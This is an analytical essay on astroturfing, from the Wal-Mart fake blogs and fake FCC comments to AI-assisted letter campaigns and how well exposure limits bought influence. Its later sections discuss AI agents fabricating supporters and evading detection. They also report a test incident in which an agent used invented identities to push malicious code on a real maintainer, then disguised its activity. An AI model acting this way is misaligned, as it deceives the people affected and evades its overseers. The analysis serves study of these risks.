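Edelman, a large public relations firm, set up Working Families for Wal-Mart in December 2005 to counter two union-backed groups that criticised Wal-Mart. PR Watch's *Wal-Mart Gives up Pretense of Independent Group* described it as a fake citizens' group that Edelman ran with Wal-Mart's money. The funding was public. According to SourceWatch's *Working Families for Wal-Mart*, a company spokeswoman told the Associated Press that Wal-Mart partly funded the group. HuffPost's *Wal-Mart Astroturf Campaign Employs Former Bush 'Attack Dogs'* reported that early wire stories named Wal-Mart as its largest backer. It was harder for readers to see that Wal-Mart's own public relations firm ran the group.

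The worst embarrassment came from "Wal-Marting Across America", a blog that seemed to be the diary of an ordinary couple touring the country in a motor home and stopping in Wal-Mart car parks. In October 2006, BusinessWeek revealed that the couple had financial backing. PR Watch's *Front Group's Fake Blog Just One of Wal-Mart's Recent Woes* reported that Working Families had paid for the trip, and that one of the bloggers, a Washington Post photographer, agreed to repay $2,200. Richard Edelman, the head of Wal-Mart's PR firm, apologised and said the error was entirely his firm's. CNNMoney's *Wal-Mart PR firm pulls fake blog stunt, and runs for cover* (2006) considered this a sound business decision. The firm then admitted to two more fake blogs. Consumerist's *Edelman Reveals 2 More Walmart Flogs* (2006) described one of them, Paid Critics, which claimed to expose the unions and other vested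 interests behind attacks on Wal-Mart.

Wal-Mart eventually took over the group and removed Edelman from the project. It planned to feature employees and customers instead of outside supporters, presumably because it thought people with an obvious connection to the company would now help it more than supposedly independent ones.

It is hard to say how much of this the exposure caused. The group had already lost its chairman, the civil rights leader Andrew Young, who resigned in August 2006 over remarks about Jewish, Korean and Arab shopkeepers. The group was also only one part of a much larger effort. An article reprinted by Reclaim Democracy says Edelman had spent 15 months running a campaign it called "Candidate Wal-Mart", which included launching $4 prescriptions in 49 states. None of these accounts shows that Wal-Mart lost sales over the blogs.

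"Candidate Wal-Mart" was a reputation campaign, so it had no election day. A company that wants a better reputation needs people to keep believing its supporters, so exposure reduces the supporters' value whenever it comes. Reputation campaigns are therefore the most favourable case for the claim that bought influence defeats itself. Yet Wal-Mart seems to have lost little more than the supporters' group.

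### Millions of comments about the internet

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal the net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received over 22 million comments, a record. The New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

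Broadband companies had paid for about 8.5 million of the fake comments. Common Dreams (2021) reported that they spent $4.2 million through Broadband for America, a non-profit whose members included AT&T, Comcast and Charter. The money went to lead generators, firms that collect potential customers' details. These firms were supposed to recruit real supporters by offering gift cards and prize draw entries, but nearly all of them made up the responses. The campaign also produced half a million letters to Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC*. On average, the companies paid just under 50 cents per message.

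There were also fake comments in favour of net neutrality. The Attorney General's report attributed more than 7 million of them to a single college student, who used automated software to approach the industry's total without a budget of millions.

Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, but the broadband companies paid no penalty. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported that the Attorney General had found no evidence that the companies knew about the fraud. Law&Crime quoted her conclusion that she had not found them in violation of New York law, although their conduct "raises serious concerns". The companies had ordered real supporters and received invented ones, so they may have been victims in a sense. But a sponsor who hires contractors and does not check their work gets the comments without the legal risk, which lowers *c*, the cost of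 exposure in the earlier formula.

People noticed the fake comments before the FCC voted on repealing net neutrality. Josh Shapiro, then Pennsylvania's attorney general, cited the stolen identities as a reason not to go ahead, but the FCC voted for the repeal in December 2017. Establishing who was behind the comments took much longer. BuzzFeed News published an investigation in 2019, and New York's attorney general released findings in May 2021, nearly three and a half years after the vote. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* pointed out that the two sets of findings closely matched.

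Not everyone thinks the fake comments should have stopped the FCC. The law-review article *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* calls the alarm overwrought and blames it on a misunderstanding of what public comments are for. If agencies weigh arguments rather than count votes, the FCC could have thrown out 18 million fake comments and reached the same decision on the rest. But the industry evidently thought numbers mattered, because it paid for comments in bulk. The Attorney General found that the comments were meant to give the FCC "cover", which suggests the intended audience was the press and Congress as much as the agency's lawyers.

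The fake comments probably did not cause the repeal. Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, had voted against the rules when the FCC adopted them in 2015, and he now led a three-to-two Republican majority. The comments also had little to do with what happened after the repeal. A new Democratic majority restored the rules in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, ruling that the FCC lacked the authority to impose them.

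### Twenty thousand emails and a 7–5 vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The agency expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. It usually receives fewer than ten comments on a proposal, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules, and the board rejected them 7 to 5.

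The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". In August 2025, Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired the company, claimed in a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections that the platform had "made the ultimate difference" (Takemura, *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*). Most people learned about the campaign only in February 2026, from the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*.

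Klink did not tell the newspaper who had paid for the emails. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. That connection is a good reason to ask whether Sempra was involved, but the firm has more than 100 clients, and nobody has shown that Sempra paid.

It is also unclear how many of the emails were false. The agency wrote to 172 of the people named on them and got five replies. Two confirmed that they had sent an email, and three said they knew nothing about it. Mary Nichols, a former head of California's state air regulator, correctly wrote in *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that a majority of respondents had disowned their comments, but that majority was three people. Even if the five were a random sample, the true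 share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably were not, since someone who never sent an email may be more likely to answer an odd question about it.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three had forgotten. Takemura also reported that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written, and that several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The platform may simply have sent those messages on the writers' behalf.

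The claim that CiviClick used AI to produce the emails is an allegation. The Los Angeles Times at first suggested that it had. An early version of the article, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, said it was not clear how AI had been used, despite the headline. After publication, Clevinger told the newspaper that AI had not written the letters, although CiviClick was using it in other campaigns. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura that he was highly sceptical of this denial, but neither he nor Clevinger has published evidence.

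Whether a person or a program wrote the letters may matter legally, though it makes little difference to the three people who disowned them. In August 2026 California's legislature passed a bill that forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person has contacted a government agency. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) reported that the senator behind the bill had cited this campaign. If Clevinger is right, the ban would not have applied to the campaign's letters, even if somebody forged them.

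Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink agreed, though he makes his living from such campaigns. The board also faced many other pressures. Nearly 40 local governments and 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The local US Attorney, a Trump appointee, had warned the board that he would go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting online or in person, many of them worried about costs. Before the vote, a coalition that included the gas company had already weakened and delayed the rules, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*.

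In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, AQMD board members who voted no cited a $7 billion cost and the danger of overregulation. They also credited "an effort to educate the public" and said that the board had not overruled its staff in this way for over 25 years. If one of the seven opponents had voted yes, the vote would have been tied 6–6, and a tied motion normally fails. The emails therefore decided the outcome only if they won over at least two of the seven. This is possible, but nobody has identified two members whose votes the emails changed.

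The exposure has not brought the rules back. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that, after the vote, the board agreed 7–4 to consider weaker options. By March 2026 the agency had set no date to return to the subject. Environmental groups had asked the state's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, but no formal investigation had begun.

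### A letter that changed sides

In August 2026 a new organisation called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians, asking them to write to Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general. Bonta was leading a lawsuit by 12 states against Paramount's $111 billion takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. The organisation warned that the lawsuit could lead to the loss of thousands of jobs in California, because Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, had reportedly threatened to move the studio to another state.

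On 20 August Rachel Antell, an archival producer who opposed the merger, tried the group's website. She described the result in The Contrarian. The site asked about a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job or struggled to make ends meet. Instead, she typed, "Thank you AG Bonta for working to BLOCK THE MERGER and save media jobs." The software produced a letter in her name urging Bonta to drop his opposition to the merger. The letter also described how hard it had once been to find steady work, which she had never mentioned.

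Antell was not a neutral witness, but the group did not dispute her main point. In a follow-up in The Contrarian, she quoted an email in which its spokesman, Tanner Kelly, conceded that she had "uncovered something that should not have happened". He said the group had strengthened its safeguards against inventing personal details, but his statement, as she quoted it, did not cover the reversal of her opinion. Kelly also objected that she had knowingly given an advocacy campaign a contrary answer to test the system, and he said that thousands of real Californians had taken part. When she checked the site again, the survey was closed.

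The use of AI is much better established here than in the gas-appliance campaign. Kelly calls the letters "AI-assisted", and a company he founded supplies the software. It is less clear whether the software reversed anyone's message besides Antell's, and whether it did so by design or by mistake. Users could read a draft before sending it, so an attentive opponent of the campaign would have caught the change, as Antell did. A supporter might well have sent a letter describing an invented hardship without minding much.

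Nobody has established who paid for the campaign. The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026) reported that the group was incorporated in June and would not name its donors. Kelly said the campaign operated independently of Paramount, Warner Bros. Discovery denied funding the texts, and Paramount did not respond. *Paramount Caught Using ‘Astroturf’ Group To Drum Up Fake Support For Merger* (Bode, 2026) cited this report but went further than it did by naming Paramount as the group's user.

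Unlike the air agency, Bonta could have learned about the problem before he decided. He settled anyway a month later and let the merger go ahead. In return, Paramount promised to release at least 30 films a year for five years or sell the Miramax studio, to spend an extra $300 million a year on American film production, and to set up a board to protect the editorial independence of CNN and CBS News.

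This does not show that the texts worked. The Los Angeles Times' *California AG Bonta open to Warner Bros. settlement talks* (2026) reported that by late August the governor, the mayor of Los Angeles and the Democratic candidate for governor had all urged a settlement. The paper's *California deal on Paramount-Warner Bros. merger spurs frustration, questions about political pressure* (2026) reported that on the final Sunday the states voted four times against settling, then gave in when they heard that the Writers Guild, which had brought its own lawsuit, was backing out. Bonta said that he had looked only at the law and the facts, and that other politicians' interest had not influenced him. Whether or not that is true, a governor's phone calls and a threat to move a film studio are a more plausible explanation for the settlement than a few thousand form letters, and exposing the letters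 did nothing to weaken those pressures.

### When the truth comes out in time

The same group did worse in Knoxville, Tennessee, where it campaigned for Flock cameras that read number plates. Sledge (2026) reports in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* that Ashley Smith, a mother of four, received one of the group's texts in July. She noticed that the group's site would draft an email for her only if she supported the cameras. She wrote her own instead, to her elected officials and a local blog, and accused the company of manufacturing fake neighbours. In August the county commission voted to cancel the contract. On its website, the group credited Flock with contributing experience and said it had designed and managed the campaign independently.

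Something similar may have happened in Coweta, Oklahoma, though the main account is an opinion column, The Blaze's *Nothing says fake grassroots like an email from a corpse*. Officials received nearly 300 almost identical emails in favour of a data centre. The vice mayor contacted one supposed sender, who said he opposed the project and had not written the email. Another reportedly carried the name of a man who had died two years earlier. The developer abandoned the project at the end of March 2026.

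In both places, local opponents exposed the campaign before the decision, and the sponsor's side lost. But opposition to both projects was fierce, and communities that care enough to investigate a suspicious email are also more likely to win the vote. The campaigns might have failed even if nobody had exposed them, and Flock had already lost contracts elsewhere.

The earlier formula for a buyer's average profit, *g* − *pc*, assumed that the buyer keeps the gain whether or not anyone finds out. If exposure before the decision destroys the gain, and *q* is the chance of that happening, the average becomes

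(1 − *q*)*g* − *pc*.

Suppose the stadium letters are worth $10 million to the developer, exposure would cost him $3 million, and there is an even chance that somebody exposes him. He makes $8.5 million on average if exposure can come only after the vote, and $3.5 million if it can come only before. For the letters to be unprofitable, exposure would have to cost him more than $20 million in the first case but only $10 million in the second. This calculation favors the claim that bought influence defeats itself, because it assumes that early exposure always ruins the campaign. In fact, the FCC knew about fake comments and still voted for repeal, and Bonta settled after the story about Antell's letter had appeared.

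Late exposure rarely undoes a decision. The air agency had worked on its rules for nearly two years, and reviving them would mean another round of drafting, hearings and lobbying. Companies that have merged are hard to separate. Officials can usually point to other reasons for their vote, and these may well be genuine. The discovery that support was false did not lead anyone to reverse a decision in any of the four campaigns. Four cases cannot show how often reversals happen, but a sponsor would understandably not worry much about them.

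Officials could therefore do more by checking comments before they vote. Coweta's vice mayor discovered the problem by contacting just one person. Two county commissioners in North Carolina discovered it when they replied to emails from another CiviClick campaign, which supported a gas pipeline. An agency that received 20,000 emails would need to check a sample. With 100 replies from randomly chosen senders, it could estimate the share of false letters to within about 10 percentage points. But only 3% of the people the South Coast agency contacted replied. At that rate, it would have to write to about 3,400 people to get 100 replies, and those who answered might still not be typical.

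## Whether bought influence limits itself for an AI acting at scale

People planned every campaign described so far, even those that relied on software to write or send the messages. An AI agent, an AI system that can use tools and work through many steps without supervision, could in principle plan and run a whole campaign. It could invent supporters or pay real ones, because a sponsor told it to or because winning support would help it complete some other task. If bought influence defeats itself, the largest of these campaigns would fail without anyone having to stop them.

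Bought influence limits itself for an AI acting at scale only if audiences discount support they know an AI bought or fabricated, and only if they find out that it did. The agent or its operator must also lose more from being discovered than the campaign gained, and that loss must grow faster than the gain as the campaign gets larger.

Bought influence may limit itself when an AI agent fabricates thousands of supporters. They share an origin and a purpose, so an investigator who traces one may be able to trace the rest. The agent can also leave a written record that its operator can search. An operator who discovers the deception can switch the agent off, a much heavier loss than Wal-Mart suffered over its fake blogs. An agent that needed people's trust for years would have the most to lose.

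On the other hand, proof of who was behind a campaign usually comes from insiders and documents, and invented supporters cannot talk to a reporter. An AI agent can also abandon an account that attracts suspicion and open another. Much of the resulting distrust falls on honest strangers rather than on the agent. The agent may not need endorsements if it can persuade people by argument.

### An illustrative model of exposure

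The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Suppose that an agent produces *n* fabricated endorsements, that investigators have an independent 0.1% chance, *t*, of tracing each one, and that tracing one exposes them all. The campaign stays hidden only if every endorsement escapes, so its chance of exposure, *p*, is 1 − (1 − *t*)ⁿ. That is about 10% with 100 endorsements, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000.

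If exposure forfeits everything, the expected gain is

*n*(1 − *t*)ⁿ,

which peaks when *n* is close to 1/*t*, or 1,000 endorsements. Each new endorsement adds one unit but puts all the others at risk, and beyond 1,000 the added risk outweighs the added unit. The table compares this case with two others. In one, the agent keeps a fifth of its gain even if somebody exposes it. In the other, it works in separate batches of 100, and exposing one batch does not expose the rest.

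| Endorsements | Chance that at least one is traced | Expected gain if exposure forfeits everything | Expected gain if a fifth is safe | Expected gain with separate batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 90 | 92 | 90 |
| 500 | 39% | 303 | 343 | 452 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 494 | 905 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 270 | 616 | 1,810 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 34 | 1,027 | 4,524 |

The limit appears only in the third column, and it depends on exposure destroying nearly all of the gain. If the agent keeps about 12% or more of the gain even after exposure, every additional endorsement raises its expected gain.

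When the agent secures the whole gain before exposure, as when a council votes before anyone discovers the letters, exposure can add a penalty but cannot take back the gain. Suppose the penalty equals the value of 3,000 endorsements. A campaign of 1,000 then loses the value of about 900 endorsements on average, but a campaign of 5,000 gains about 2,000, because the chance of exposure cannot rise above 100% while the gain keeps growing. This is the opposite of the fourth premise. A fixed penalty therefore deters only small campaigns, and a penalty meant to deter large ones would have to grow with the campaign.

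Splitting the endorsements into separate batches weakens the limit just as much, though perhaps less than the last column suggests. With 5,000 endorsements in 50 batches, investigators would expose nearly five batches on average. A council that learned of five fake groups supporting the same stadium would presumably doubt the sixth, even without proof. The spillover that Walker and Le found among advocacy groups would then also hurt the rest of the agent's own campaign.

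The model also assumes that investigators trace each endorsement independently. If the endorsements all share a hidden pattern that investigators either can or can't recognise, the chance of exposure barely depends on how many there are. Even where the limit exists, it may be too high to help. The council in the stadium example received only 200 letters, and a campaign of that size would have an 18% chance of exposure.

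### Swarms that look like crowds

The main warning that AI will remove the limits on human campaigns is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025). They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time and pursue shared goals while varying what they say. The agents also adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms at once.

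Their central worry is "synthetic consensus", in which many seemingly independent voices make an opinion look more widely held than it is. Someone who is fooled by this makes the same mistake as a shopper who takes five reviews bought by one seller for five honest ones. A swarm could mislead thousands of people this way, with different messages for each community.

In the model, a swarm lowers *t*, because detectors that look for accounts posting in sync would miss accounts that behave differently from each other. Varied behaviour also makes it harder to use one account to find the rest. Schroeder and colleagues still recommend constant monitoring for unlikely patterns of coordination. They don't expect it to stop every swarm, but hope it will make discovery more likely and more expensive for the operator.

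Much of this is a forecast, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge by separating documented trends from projections. Their main historical example could also suggest that mass-produced messages mostly reach people who already agree. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large influence campaign on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators were expensive and slow to learn from their failures, and that AI can help with both. That is plausible, but making messages cheaper does not guarantee that they will reach more people.

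They also point out that some operators may welcome exposure, because the discovery of a manipulation campaign can cause as much confusion as the campaign itself. The third premise then fails completely, since exposure benefits the operator. This applies to a government that wants its rival's citizens to distrust each other, but not to a seller who wants customers to trust a product.

In another example, the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network repeats articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that programs that gather training text for language models will collect them. Exposing the network warns human readers, but it does not remove the articles' influence from a model that has already learned from them. The network's operators would have achieved part of their aim before anyone found out.

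Menczer, who co-wrote the article, has also simulated how fake accounts could manipulate a social network. He wrote in Salon that infiltration, which means getting real users to follow the fake accounts, was by far the most effective tactic. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), an earlier version of the work, simulated networks in which people either post something new or repost an item from their feeds. People repost the items that seem best, but posts from fake accounts are worthless and can look better than they are.

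The average quality of what people shared fell abruptly once they followed about 1% or more of the fake accounts. Beyond that point, it made little difference how deceptive the fake posts were. Targeting influential users did little extra damage when few people followed the fake accounts. When many did, it did less damage than targeting users at random, because the worthless posts were concentrated in the feeds of a few popular accounts and relatively few reached other feeds.

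These results suggest that a swarm would gain more from reaching many ordinary people than from writing brilliant messages. They do not show whether its influence would limit itself, because nobody in the simulation by Lou and colleagues discovers a fake account or stops following one. The simulation also measures the quality of the posts in circulation, not what anyone believes after reading them.

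### Whether people discount a machine

Exposing an AI swarm might do more damage than exposing a human campaign if people distrust anything written by AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each read an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

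The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but their support rose by only 0.11 points more than that of people who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, which was not a statistically significant difference, though among older participants the gap was about 3 points.

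Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, and they called the AI an expert, which may have reassured readers. A British experiment that did not call the AI an expert also found that labeling had little effect on opinions. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people an article about universal basic income, designed to look like a BBC page. Half of the versions ended with a note that ChatGPT had produced the article. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but it had no significant effect on support for the policy.

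*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a conflicting experiment, in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as AI than when the same arguments were labelled as human. But people may judge an argument weak and still be swayed by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment on chatbots that flatter their users. Explicit warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

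What people do discount is a known intention to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot worked in the same way for everyone, but the information about it varied:

| What people learned before the conversation | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
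|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| They would be talking to an AI | 13.1 |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label that said only "AI" probably failed because people already knew. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. The longer notice described the chatbot's position, how it would argue, and its instructions to conceal its goal. People who received this notice argued against the chatbot more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, each by about a third of a scale point.

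This is good evidence for the first premise and some evidence for the third, since the sponsor's reputation suffered. It also fits Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model. But the chatbot kept half its effect on people who knew what it was trying to do. In the exposure model, an agent that kept half its gain would always benefit from a larger campaign.

The comparison is not exact, because these people learned of the chatbot's purpose before the conversation. Exposure comes afterwards and may make people angrier. The participants also stayed in the conversation because they were in a study. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people who received such a notice from a real campaign might leave, which would reduce the campaign's influence more than the experiment could show. But the notice might lose its effect as people got used to it.

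### Persuasion without an endorser

The chatbot's remaining influence came from its arguments, since nobody thought it was an independent supporter. An AI that argues well enough may not need to buy endorsements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated a policy before and after discussing it with a stranger for a median of 14 minutes. They did not know whether the stranger was a person or an AI.

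The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a conversation about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, they narrowed the gap but did not close it.

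The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell which partners had made more false claims.

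In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

The partners in these conversations had no name, credentials or apparent independence to make them more credible, so discounting their words as paid endorsements would reduce the AI's influence only a little. Some participants may have assumed they were talking to an ordinary person with no stake, but almost nobody in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could have made that mistake, and the chatbot there was about equally persuasive.

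Persuasion by argument is limited in a different way, because its effect fades. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. An agent would have to keep talking to people if it wanted lasting support, but not if it only needed them to sign a petition that afternoon.

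Hackenburg and colleagues consider whether AI persuasion might limit itself because people learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as machine-made. They say the evidence for this is weak so far, citing the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. They put more weight on practical barriers. Platforms control who can contact their users, few people will discuss policy with a stranger for 14 minutes without being paid, and the number of people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is.

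Those barriers protect the public better than they protect officials. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit them. The auditors might be three people who read the system's output every day for work. The system wouldn't need thousands of endorsements to reach them, so it would hardly face the risk of exposure that grows with each endorsement.

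### One maintainer's refusal

An AI agent has already fabricated an endorsement to influence a real person, though only during a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI systems, disclosed the case on 4 August 2026, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity puzzle using seven AI models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

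In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the puzzle. The agent used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. Willison (2026), a programmer who quoted from the institute's technical report, noted that a second account posed as another human user and endorsed the change. This was astroturfing on a very small scale. A member of the public publicly warned that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

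The refusal shows that a fabricated endorsement can fail even if nobody knows who fabricated it. The maintainer could inspect the code, so they did not have to rely on a supposed reviewer's opinion. Many other audiences cannot check for themselves. A shopper cannot test a kettle before buying it, and a council cannot try out a stadium.

One refusal is weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed. Even if half of all maintainers would have accepted the code, there was an even chance of a refusal. A low success rate would also be little comfort if an agent could try many times. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it described the margin between failure and success in several cases as "narrow", because it depended on people being vigilant.

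The case also bears on how much an agent loses when it is exposed. When people challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, so exposing one identity did not make it give up. The institute's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour had begun, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Being switched off is the kind of total loss that the exposure model requires, but it came from an operator that was able and willing to impose it.

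AISI advises caution in interpreting the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of their safety filters, and errors in the instructions made some of the puzzles look impossible to solve as intended. It is also unclear whether the agent understood that the people were real. But nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and agents sometimes behaved this way even when the instructions were correct.

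Experts drew different lessons from the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasised the human decisions that had made the behaviour possible, and said she worried more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, thought it extremely serious. He said similar behaviour had appeared in models from several companies, even though the companies had "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it.

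This disagreement matters for the third premise, which depends on deterrence. If people decide whether agents fabricate support, heavier penalties for those people should reduce fabrication. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, took a similar view in the same article and called for a system of accountability for what agents do. But if agents fabricate support as a by-product of pursuing other goals, and their developers cannot reliably prevent it, penalties will work less well, because they would give developers a stronger reason to look for a solution but would not ensure that they find one.

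### If cheap praise becomes worthless

Audiences might adapt by ignoring endorsements that take no money or effort to make. In the earlier example, honest reviewers praised 90% of good products and 30% of bad ones. If 99 out of every 100 reviewers were fabricated and always gave praise, a reader who knew this would raise her estimate that a product was good from 50% to only 50.2% after a favourable review. An agent would gain almost nothing by adding another fake review, so bought influence would have limited itself without anyone exposing a particular campaign. But praise from an honest stranger would also raise her estimate by only 0.2 percentage points.

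How quickly audiences would reach that point is uncertain. In the British experiment by Wang and colleagues, one article with an AI label did not make people significantly more worried about misinformation in general. Suspicion may spread faster where nothing is labeled. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on suspicion in Amazon book reviews, cites research in which people trusted AI-written text less when they believed that only some of the items in front of them came from an AI. Amazon sells both AI-written and human-written books, and readers can suspect any book whose origin they cannot verify, including some written by people.

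Schroeder and colleagues expect many readers who stop trusting strangers to turn to people with verified accounts, large followings or existing fame, while ordinary participants fade from view. They also see a possible benefit if people rely more on professional journalists, who are accountable for what they publish. Platforms might do less to stop manipulation than their users would like, because fake accounts raise the activity figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to limit manipulation only enough to keep users from leaving.

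Proof that an account belongs to a real person would make fake supporters harder to create. It would not show whether anyone had paid that person, and criminals can take over verified accounts. Millions of people online have no identity documents, and dissidents and whistleblowers may need to stay anonymous for safety. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously and reverifying them periodically to make hijacking harder. This would protect some dissidents if they trusted whoever did the verifying.

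A commitment that requires a sacrifice is useful only if it requires more from a dishonest speaker than from an honest one. Suppose the council charged $20 for each letter about the stadium. A campaign of 200 letters would cost $4,000, which is trivial if the letters are worth $10 million to the developer. A resident with a mild objection might well decide not to write. The fee would stop an agent with no money, but it would give a rich sponsor a larger share of the letters.

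Speaking at a public meeting is a better test, since it takes a resident an evening and software cannot do it. To fill the room, an agent would have to hire people, who could talk about it afterwards. If each of 200 hired speakers had the 1% chance of talking assumed earlier for each insider, the chance that at least one would talk is 87%. Personal acquaintance is a similar test, because an agent cannot have lived next door for ten years. But it can become a familiar name in an online group, and Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to settle into communities for long periods.

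These adaptations would therefore restrain an agent mainly by forcing it to buy support from real people instead of inventing it. It would again have to pay fees and leave witnesses, and the second and fourth premises would be about as strong as they are for human campaigns, which often succeed. Honest people who cannot attend the meeting, including those who work evenings or fear their employer, would immediately lose their say. That might be enough for an agent that wanted to stop a council from hearing objections.

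The adaptations would also do little to limit direct persuasion. Readers who ignore who supports a proposal have to judge the arguments for it, and AI systems already argue more persuasively than champion debaters in text conversations.
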